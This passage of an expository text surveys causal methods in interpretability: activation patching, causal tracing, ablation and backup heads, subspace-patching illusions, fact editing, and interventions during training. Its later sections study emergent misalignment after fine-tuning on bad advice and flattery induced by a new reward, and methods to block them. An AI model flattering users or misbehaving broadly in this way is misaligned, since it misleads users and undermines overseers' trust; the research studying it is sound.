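2. Run it again on one of the prompts, but replace the chosen activation with the stored value from the other. Let the later layers compute as usual.
3. Compare the output with the output of the same prompt without the replacement.

Denoising copies an activation from the prompt that produces the behaviour into a run on the other prompt, and noising does the reverse. In the example, denoising gives 0.30 and noising gives 0.50. Researchers usually repeat the procedure for every component and average the results over many pairs of prompts.

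### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to language models with a study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model family. In the main example, the model continued the prompt "The nurse said that" with "she" at a probability of 22.4% and "he" at 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The researchers measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave the neuron the value it takes with "man".

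Part of this total effect comes from the meaning of "man" rather than from bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 after "nurse" but would still prefer "he" after "man", giving a total effect of about 12. The neurons that carry the effect may therefore process grammatical gender in general. Another test in the study avoids this problem. The sentence "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" can continue with "was caring", which suggests that "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", which suggests that "she" is the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" shouldn't affect which continuation the model prefers unless it associates the professions with a gender.

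On this second test, patching ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the selection procedure's first six choices were in layers 4 and 5. This match doesn't show that only those ten heads contribute to the effect. Many of the others reduced it, so a set that excludes them can match the total more easily.

The separate effects of the heads nearly added up to the effect of patching them all at once. On the professions test, however, the separate effects of neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, while patching them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Part of this gap probably comes from measuring effects as proportional changes in a ratio. If ten neurons each raised the ratio by 60%, their separate effects would add up to 6, but together they would multiply the ratio by 110. On a logarithmic scale, the same ten neurons would not interact at all,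 so the size of an interaction depends partly on how researchers measure the outcome.

### Tracing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to investigate how models recall facts. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model:

- In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers store its activations.
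- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the right answer less likely.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one activation from the clean run.

The denoising version of the indirect effect is how much the probability of "Seattle" rises from the corrupted run to the restored run. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 of those points.

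This is nearly half the total effect, but layer 15 doesn't necessarily supply half the answer. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, so the activation at layer 15 includes everything that earlier layers have added. Restoring layer 14 or 16 instead would bring back much of the same information, so adding up the effects of different layers would count it several times.

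Meng and colleagues therefore separately measured the contributions of attention and of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention contributions recovered 1.6. They also repeated the tracing with the MLPs at that position frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers helped almost as much as before. Freezing attention produced no such pattern. These results are good evidence that the MLPs in the middle layers are important for recall. No ordinary text would produce the representations that the noise creates, although Meng and colleagues report similar results with other kinds of noise.

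*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) applied causal tracing to SpiritLM, a model made by training the text model Llama 2 further on speech and text. With written prompts, the pattern was nearly identical to that of the text-only model. With the same prompts as synthesised speech, the effects were much weaker and more spread out. The researchers conclude that the model only partly reuses its mechanism for recalling facts, but they can't rule out problems in matching the speech to the text. A smaller total effect could also explain the weaker effects for speech. If the model was less sure of its answers to spoken prompts, adding noise would lower their probability by less and restoring an activation would recover less, even with the same mechanism.

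### Predicting a new answer

Patching gives stronger evidence when a hypothesis predicts a specific new answer than when it predicts only a change in probability. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested such a prediction on Google's Gemma-2-27B. A prompt lists cities with the capitals of their countries, such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris.", and ends with a new city. The researchers suspected that the model first identifies the country and then finds its capital.

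They wrote other prompts that paired universities with telephone codes, and copied the output of two attention heads from the end of one of these prompts into a run on a city prompt. Suppose the city prompt ends with Birmingham, so the right answer is London, and the university prompt ends with EPFL, which is in Switzerland, so the right answer is the Swiss telephone code. If the output of the two heads encodes the country, the patched model should answer "Bern".

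In at least 73% of cases, patching moved the predicted capital into the model's ten most likely answers, and in more than 40% it made that capital the most likely answer. Without patching, the capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The predicted capital is not the right answer to either prompt, so this result would be hard to explain unless the heads carry information about the country. The model may also use other routes, since patching did not always work, and the mechanism was weaker and noisier in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

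### When noising and denoising disagree

The most thoroughly studied example of interactions comes from a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) identified a circuit for this task, a set of components that together produce the behaviour. Some of its 26 attention heads detect the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers usually measure performance by the margin, the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names.

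Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each head in both directions, using comparison prompts in which no name is repeated. For one name mover, denoising raised the margin by 2.58, but noising lowered it by only 0.29. The head can contribute a lot to the right answer, but removing it has little effect when the rest of the model has the normal prompt. The heads that detect repetition show the opposite pattern. Restoring one has almost no effect when the prompt has no repeated name for the other heads to process, but removing one during the normal task does harm.

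The choice of direction therefore changes which heads look important. Denoising ranks that name mover first, and noising ranks it only 12th. But denoising places eight of the nine heads that detect and track the repetition outside the top 26. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.51 across all 144 heads, and 0.15 for the same task in GPT-2 medium.

A formula explains when the interaction will be small:

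interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H̄ is the average curvature of the later computation that combines them. If the prompts are nearly the same, both changes are small and so is their product. In a grammar test that changed one word from singular to plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to explain why the effects in Vig and colleagues' attention study were nearly additive, since those prompts differed only in a pronoun.

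Choosing very similar prompts doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide parts of the mechanism. When the comparison prompt only swaps the two names, one of them is still repeated, so heads that detect the repetition are less likely to change. With such prompts, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising.

One group of heads can help the model when another group is intact and harm it when that group is disabled. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, which is less than the 4.75 lost by replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit. Replacing the heads outside the circuit lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already disabled.

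### Compensation after an ablation

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero. Researchers often use it to test whether a behaviour depends on the component, but other components may change their output in response. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one layer of a language model, later layers could compensate, which they called the Hydra effect.

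An important component can look nearly useless when other components compensate for its removal. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing GPT-2 small's three main name movers lowers the margin by only 0.28 from its normal 2.57. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads, and removing these along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

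Neither a completely dormant backup nor an irrelevant head affects the intact model's output. To distinguish them, Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect twice, once with the name movers present and once without, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which suggests that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

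The test that produced the 94% figure was somewhat easy to pass, because earlier researchers had also found the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads then mattered. Freezing the selected heads gives better evidence that they do the repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held these heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the same heads and found that only four of the eight backups behave like name movers. Three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Some of the others did become more important, including one whose effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies removed heads. Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with outputs from another prompt. Zero may be unlike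 anything the later layers normally receive, so some of the compensation may be a response to an unusual input.

Another way to deal with compensation is to block it. Philosophers illustrate the idea with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

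*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) applied this idea to language models. Its method patches a set of components while holding some later components at their normal values so that they can't compensate, and averages over many choices of which to hold. In GPT-2, ordinary noising makes the backups (0.74) appear more important than the name movers (0.14). Partly blocking compensation reverses the order, with effects of 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

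Both pairs of numbers can be correct, because they come from different interventions. The 0.14 is the better guide to the effect of removing the name movers from a working model, because the backups will still be there. The 1.16 is the better measure of how much the name movers contribute during normal operation.

Testing every combination of components would take far too long in a large model, so the researchers also trained an algorithm to find sets whose removal has a large effect. Across 15 pairings of model and task, its circuits were about as good as those found by patching one head at a time. With one configuration per model, the algorithm scored 0.65 against 0.64 for how much damage removing the circuit did, and both methods scored 0.59 for how well the circuit performed alone. Holding every eligible later component fixed made the results worse on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made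 the circuits more specific to their tasks but worse on the other two measures. The algorithm's clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it took about 15 minutes instead of 97. Blocking compensation corrects the error in the name-mover example, but so far it hasn't reliably improved the search for circuits.

### Patching a single direction

A component's activation usually contains information about many things, and researchers may want to change only one of them. If a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, they can replace only the part of the activation that lies along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) showed that this replacement can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

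Suppose, for example, that a component outputs two numbers, (a, b). The first is 1 on one kind of prompt and −1 on another, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on both kinds, although changing it would affect later layers. The model must therefore distinguish the prompts in some other component.

Suppose we now patch from the first kind of prompt to the second along the diagonal, the direction in which a and b increase equally. The two activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their components along the diagonal are (½, ½) and (−½, −½). Replacing the second component with the first adds (1, 1), which changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Now b is 1 and the output changes.

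The diagonal seems to represent the difference between the prompts, because its value depends on the kind of prompt and patching it changes the output. But it combines a number that the model ignores with a normally dormant pathway. A probe direction that is readable but has no steering effect produces the opposite error. Replacing the whole activation reveals the problem with the diagonal, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. A much larger effect for one direction than for the whole component is therefore a warning sign.

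The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, since the search doesn't restrict how that direction affects the output. Makelov and colleagues found cases of this in GPT-2, in both the name task and factual recall. They don't reject the method altogether, because they also found a direction in the name task that passed their checks.

In a reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. The objection matters for anyone who wants an automatic test for illusions, but the arithmetic above still shows that a successful patch isn't enough to establish that the model normally uses the direction.

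### Where to edit a fact

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to develop ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one MLP in the middle layers. For example, it can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This is weak evidence that the tracing had found where the model stores facts, because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded 99.6% of the time. The stronger claim for ROME is that its edits carry over to new wordings without changing unrelated facts.

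Peter Hase and colleagues tested the connection between tracing and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers where tracing finds the largest effects. They found that the tracing results were essentially no help in choosing which MLP layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were related to editing success, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

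One explanation is that later layers read the residual stream, which is a running total, so a large enough addition at any of many layers could override the old answer, wherever it came from. Meng and colleagues themselves suggested that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply an answer, but not that it supplied the original one. Makelov and colleagues add that an edit like ROME's resembles patching a single direction, so it may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

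Hase and colleagues' finding is compatible with the tracing results. Restoring the activation at layer 15 does bring back much of the answer after noise is added, but this doesn't establish that layer 15 is the best place to change the answer permanently. Developers who need to choose a layer should therefore test edits at several.

### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind activation patching:

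- Circuit completeness means that the components the researchers target account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity means that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- Metric sufficiency means that the measure of behaviour reflects the property the researchers care about.

Backup heads can violate the first, and the diagonal patch violates the second. The third would fail if researchers treated the whole difference between "nurse" and "man" as bias.

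Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers, covering patching and three other approaches. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five used a result, such as the effect of an ablation, to support a causal claim without explaining which assumptions would justify that inference. Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether they are making a causal claim, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed.

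The audit has serious limits, most of which Lin and Liu acknowledge. They chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person classified them, so the results can't show how common the omission is. In a second audit, two people classified 30 papers and again found no such section. But these two read only the abstracts and basic publication details, where a separate section could hardly appear, so their result adds very little. They also agreed only weakly about which papers had partly disclosed their assumptions.

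Reviewers who look for a dedicated section can also miss tests reported elsewhere in a paper. In their paper on the name task, Wang and colleagues removed groups of heads together, which tested whether the first components they had identified were the only ones that mattered, and so found the backup heads. Lin and Liu nevertheless classify the paper as having no test that could prove its assumptions wrong.

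### From a mechanism to its origin in training

Even a complete account of these mechanisms would not identify the training data that produced them, because every run in a patching experiment uses the same weights.

Vig and colleagues made one comparison that involves training, between a trained GPT-2 small model and one with random weights. The total effect on the professions test was 112.3 in the trained model and 0.12 in the random one, so training as a whole clearly produced the effect. But comparing all of the training with none of it can't show whether the model learned to associate nurses with women from news reports, novels or something else.

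Knowing which attention heads carry the bias wouldn't show which training texts it came from either. Two models could learn the same association from different texts and still use similar heads. Models that learned it from the same texts could also use different heads because their random seeds differed.

Researchers could extend mediation analysis to training by comparing two models that differ only in, for example, whether their training used a new reward. X would be the reward, and M would be a component's activation on a given prompt. To measure Y(0, M(1)), they would run the model trained with the old reward but substitute the component's activation from the model trained with the new reward. This would show how much of the reward's effect on flattery passes through that component in the finished models. The method would require a second training run, and the activation would have to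 mean the same thing in both models, which is more plausible if both started from the same checkpoint and the later training was short. It would not show whether the model could have learned to flatter without changing that component. Researchers would have to intervene on the component during training to test that.

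## Intervening on internal features during training

A new reward might make a model flatter people by strengthening an internal feature, such as a direction in its activations that represents agreement with the user. Researchers can test whether the reward strengthens the feature by comparing models trained with and without the reward, and whether the feature causes flattery by steering or patching it in a finished model. Both tests can give positive results even if none of the reward's effect on flattery passes through the feature.

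For example, suppose half the test prompts are about facts and half are about the user's own writing. The reward strengthens the feature only on prompts about facts, and the feature increases flattery only on prompts about writing. Both effects appear in averages over all the prompts, but they never occur on the same prompt. Steering might also add ten units of the feature when training added only half a unit, and half a unit could be too little to change any answer.

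Researchers can test this more directly by blocking the feature, or fixing its value, during training. Suppose the new reward raises flattery from 10% to 50% in ordinary training, but only from 10% to 20% when researchers fix the feature at its original value. Fixing the feature has then removed 30 points of the 40-point increase. The experiment also needs runs with the old reward and the feature fixed, because fixing it may change flattery even without the new reward.

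### Induction heads and in-context learning

The longest line of work on this problem concerns induction heads, which copy repeated sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

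Olsson and colleagues' first evidence was timing. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed neither. They pointed out that a third change, such as the model learning to combine the work of different layers, might explain both.

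They then changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. Induction normally also needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. To remove that need, the researchers mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This change lets a single layer do induction. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is stronger evidence than timing, but like an instrumental-variable analysis, it assumes that the new keys improve in-context learning only by making induction easier. They might also help heads that do something else.

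Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. For small models with MLPs, they considered the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning only suggestive. They did not remove heads from their largest models.

### Clamping activations throughout training

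In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened while induction heads were forming. They trained a two-layer network on sequences of two labelled handwritten characters, followed by one of them again without its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to find the matching character and copy its label. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, as the network chose between the two labels at random, then rose suddenly to 99.99%.

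Ablating heads in the finished network did not reliably show which ones mattered. Removing any one of the eight heads in the second layer made almost no difference, except for the strongest, and even without that one the network scored about 98%. With only the strongest head active, it also scored about 98%. To test whether the network needed several heads to learn, the researchers trained it from the start with only one of the eight active. Whichever head they used, the network eventually learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network did. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for it.

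The researchers also used clamping in the network with only the strongest second-layer head, setting chosen activations to particular values at every training step while the rest of the network learned. When they made a first-layer head attend perfectly to the previous token from the beginning, the loss still fell suddenly in much the same way. When they supplied the whole output of the first layer, the sudden fall took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except the copying of the label, the loss fell smoothly from the start. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: passing on the previous token, matching the character, and copying the label.

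A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why this could produce a sudden change. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at a rate proportional to

bc(1 − abc)

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, a initially grows at a rate of about 0.01, so it hardly changes until b and c have grown. If researchers clamp b and c at 1, the rate becomes 1 − a, which is initially 0.9, so a starts growing 90 times faster.

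Singh and colleagues then changed the training data. Adding more kinds of character slowed down only matching, and adding more labels slowed down only copying. Either change delayed the sudden improvement. This comes close to testing a whole causal chain, because the researchers varied the data and isolated the part of the mechanism through which it acted. However, the network was very small, the task was artificial, and the outcome was when the network acquired an ability, which it did in every case.

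### Training without practice at copying

Later work casts doubt on the broader claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one, they excluded from the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the preceding token. These tokens, 31.7% of the total, stayed in the model's input, but it was not directly trained to predict them.

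The table compares the two models at the end of training. In the abstract tasks, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model usually can't copy the answer from the prompt. In some of the 34 tasks, the right answer happened to appear among the examples, so the researchers repeated the tests with those examples excluded.

| Measure | Ordinary training | No practice at copying |
|---|---|---|
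| Heads that ever showed a strong induction pattern, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on abstract tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The two models also acquired the abstract abilities at about the same time. This kind of in-context learning therefore doesn't seem to require many strong induction heads, at least at the modest accuracy that models of this size reach. One strong head and several weak ones remained, so the experiment can't rule out a contribution from induction heads.

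Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of tokens left out at random, to check whether the loss of copying was due only to having fewer tokens to learn from. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training and 13.3% for the model trained without practice at copying. The main comparison used one seed, but two further seeds, run on different hardware and with different numerical precision, gave similar patterns.

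The study also explains much of the original coincidence in timing. When Şahin and colleagues measured in-context learning as Olsson's team had, but only on tokens that a model can't predict by copying, they no longer saw the sudden improvement in ordinary training. The old measure had mostly recorded copying, so it was bound to rise when induction heads formed.

Other heads may support the abstract tasks. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe heads that copy whole words or their meanings and are responsible for tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers removed the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

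### Suppressing attention to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened on the attention pattern itself in BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words in a text. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps into training, some of its attention heads begin to focus on words grammatically connected to the current one, such as the object of a verb. Soon afterwards, BERT gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

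The researchers added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention to grammatically connected words

A positive λ discourages this attention and a negative one encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language tasks. BLiMP tests grammar with pairs of sentences, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Attention to grammar | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
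|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Discouraging the pattern prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop, which seems too strong as a general claim. The model without the pattern still scored well above chance, and they acknowledge that it eventually found other ways to represent some of these abilities. The penalty also discourages attention to words that are useful for reasons besides grammar, and losing that information could explain the result instead. Penalising attention to other words that are equally informative would help to separate the two explanations.

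When the researchers suppressed the grammatical pattern, the loss dropped sharply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training, which suggests that the model was learning a different strategy instead. Stopping the suppression before this point let the pattern form, sometimes more strongly than usual. After longer suppression, the pattern never showed its usual sudden rise. Suppressing it for 3,000 steps gave a small benefit, but this result is less certain because the researchers chose that duration for its low loss and the advantage faded in longer runs.

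Correlations between seeds would have missed the pattern's importance, because ordinary models with more of it were not better at grammar. Chen and colleagues suggest that attention to grammar may only need to pass a threshold, which would also explain why encouraging it didn't raise the BLiMP score. They give a further reason to intervene during training instead of on the finished model. A pattern might be useful only early on, but become so closely connected to the rest of the model that removing it later does damage.

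### Blocking features during fine-tuning

Researchers have applied the same idea to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI identified "persona" features whose activations predict this misbehaviour. They found that steering along these features could produce or suppress it, which is evidence for the link from feature to behaviour. To test the whole chain from training data to feature to behaviour, researchers have to interfere with such features while the model learns from the bad examples.

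One way to intervene on a feature during training is to add it artificially. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. If models that shift further along a vector during fine-tuning also show more of the trait, the shift is a useful warning sign, but the training data could be causing both. Steering along the vector during fine-tuning is an intervention. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that fitting the data then requires less of a shift in that direction.

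The size of the resulting reduction is hard to interpret because it depends on how much the researchers add as well as on what the model would normally have learned from the data. Suppose fitting the data takes 5 units along the vector. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights learn to supply all 5. If researchers add 3 units during training, the weights learn to supply only 2, and those 2 remain when the researchers stop adding the vector. If they add 7, the weights learn to supply −2, and the model finishes with less of the trait than it had at the start. Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), avoids this particular problem by removing chosen concepts from the activations during training instead of adding a vector.

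Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised changes in selected features. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features out of many thousands. Working mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they used the following procedure:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on bad financial advice, and find the features whose activations change most on general prompts.
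2. Steer along each of these. Keep a feature if pushing it one way makes the original model misbehave and pushing it the other way makes the fine-tuned copy behave better.
3. Rank the remaining features by how much they change behaviour without making the model incoherent, and select 20.
4. Fine-tune the original model again with a penalty on those 20 features.

For a feature k that rises with misbehaviour, the penalty is

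λ × max(0, activation of k − its activation in the original model)²

so it applies only when training pushes the feature above its original level. For features that fall with misbehaviour, the difference is reversed.

Without the penalty, the model misbehaved on 40% of a separate set of prompts, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of responses were then incoherent. In another version, the researchers also froze all the layers after the one with the penalty. Misbehaviour fell from 38% to 3% with little increase in incoherence.

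The same 20 features worked for other kinds of bad example, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code. Across six kinds, the penalty reduced general misbehaviour by an average of 93%, but it reduced how often the model gave the bad answers it was trained on by only about 4%. This is good evidence that general misbehaviour normally develops through something the penalty blocks, and that learning to give the trained answers largely doesn't depend on it.

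### When the model learns another route

Those results came from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued for more passes, the misbehaviour gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so the model didn't need to change those layers to get around the penalty. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model eliminated the misbehaviour, so it depended on that layer's activations. They searched the layer again and found other features that could control the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misbehaviour lower. The model had probably learned to misbehave through features that the first penalty didn't cover.

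The main objection to measuring a feature's importance by blocking it is that fixing one feature changes the gradients of everything else, so the blocked model differs from the ordinary one in more than the missing feature. Suppose a behaviour has strength f + g, where f comes from the feature and g from another route, and training reduces the loss ½(1 − f − g)². Both routes respond to the same remaining error, 1 − f − g, but f learns nine times as fast. When the ordinary model has learned 95% of the behaviour, about 86 percentage points come from f and 9 from g.

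If researchers hold f at zero, the error stays large and keeps pushing g upwards. After the same amount of training, the blocked model has acquired 26% of the behaviour, so blocking has removed 69 percentage points, although f contributed 86 in the ordinary model. After much more training, g reaches 1 and blocking appears to have no effect, even though f still supplies 90% of the behaviour in an ordinary model. The 69-point reduction correctly measures how much blocking helps after the shorter training period, but it is not the indirect effect through f in ordinary training.

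A model can also learn a substitute mechanism when nothing blocks the usual one. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a separate built-in component for copying. On one test they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they were better at copying. The mechanism that usually produces a behaviour may only be the easiest one for that architecture to learn.

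Random controls like those in amnesic probing don't solve this problem, but they can rule out general damage from the intervention. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used such a control on models that had already been trained. Removing induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads of other kinds made little difference. The equivalent control for steering during training is to add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and for the same number of steps.

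The control has to take the same form as the intervention and restrict the model about as much. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried penalising changes to random features, but most features probably change little during fine-tuning, so this penalty would hardly restrict the model. They also tried penalising the features that changed most, chosen without the steering test, which is a more demanding comparison. Both alternatives worked less well than penalising the selected features, and at best they reduced the misbehaviour partially.

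A well-matched random control can't reveal a substitute route, because blocking an unimportant direction creates no training pressure to develop one. Researchers can look for substitutes by measuring the behaviour repeatedly during training, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did, and by searching the model trained with the block for new features that control the behaviour. Blocking the feature only briefly leaves less time for another route to develop, but Chen and colleagues' results with BERT show that even a short block can have lasting effects if it comes at a sensitive time.

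### Circuits behind gains from spurious rewards

Most studies of internal mechanisms still examine only the finished model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, for example, looks for the circuit that lets Qwen2.5-Math-7B score higher on leaked mathematics questions after training with spurious rewards. Patching suggested that the model starts to retrieve a memorised answer in the MLPs of layers 18 to 20, and that layers 21 and 22 adapt to the result.

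In the most informative test, the researchers restored the original weights in parts of the trained model. The table gives accuracy on questions they treated as leaked.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| After training with spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| The same, with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| The same, with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

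Restoring layers 18 to 20 to their weights from before the training removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. Accuracy stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench, which has no known leaked questions, so the restoration did not simply damage the model. The experiment tests weight changes that the training made, so it shows more than where the model processes the answer. It is evidence that these changes produce part of the gain in the finished model.

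In the opposite test, the researchers kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 and restored the original weights in the rest. Accuracy on MinervaMath, however, was 46%, slightly below the original model's. These layers therefore contribute only in combination with changes elsewhere.

The choice of questions is also a concern. The researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. But the original model scored 78% on the MATH-500 set when retested, which suggests that many of its earlier failures were due to chance. In another experiment, scaling ten neurons in layer 18 up or down changed accuracy by about 4 points in the expected direction. But the researchers chose neurons partly because they promoted the correct answer, so strengthening them might raise accuracy whether or not spurious rewards had changed them.

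The study therefore supports partial mediation in one trained model, but not the claim that the gain had to develop through these layers. Researchers could test that claim by repeating the training with layers 18 to 20 frozen and comparing the results with runs that freeze three other layers. Using several seeds and testing regularly on both leaked and new questions would help show whether the gain fails to develop or only develops later through other layers.

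## Tracing an observed behaviour back to its cause

Experiments that change a reward or block a feature start with a suspected cause and measure its effects. Developers often have to start with the effect instead, when a finished model does something nobody intended and they want to know what in its training or prompt caused it. Many things usually changed between the last model without the behaviour and the first model with it. Nobody may have suspected the true cause, and retraining the model once for each suspected cause would cost too much.

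Some of the difficulty would remain even with unlimited experiments. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates this with a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. To win, they had to show that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court left the first claim open only for the highest dose, and in both test cases it found no proof that the drug had caused the woman's diabetes.

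A woman deciding whether to take Lipitor needs only her probability of developing diabetes with the drug and without it. A woman who took the drug and then became ill wants to know what would have happened to her without it, which is not a prediction because she already knows what happened.

### The probability of necessity

Pearl's probability of necessity puts a number on this question. Let X be 1 for training runs that used a new reward and Y be 1 for runs that ended in a flattering model. Then

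PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

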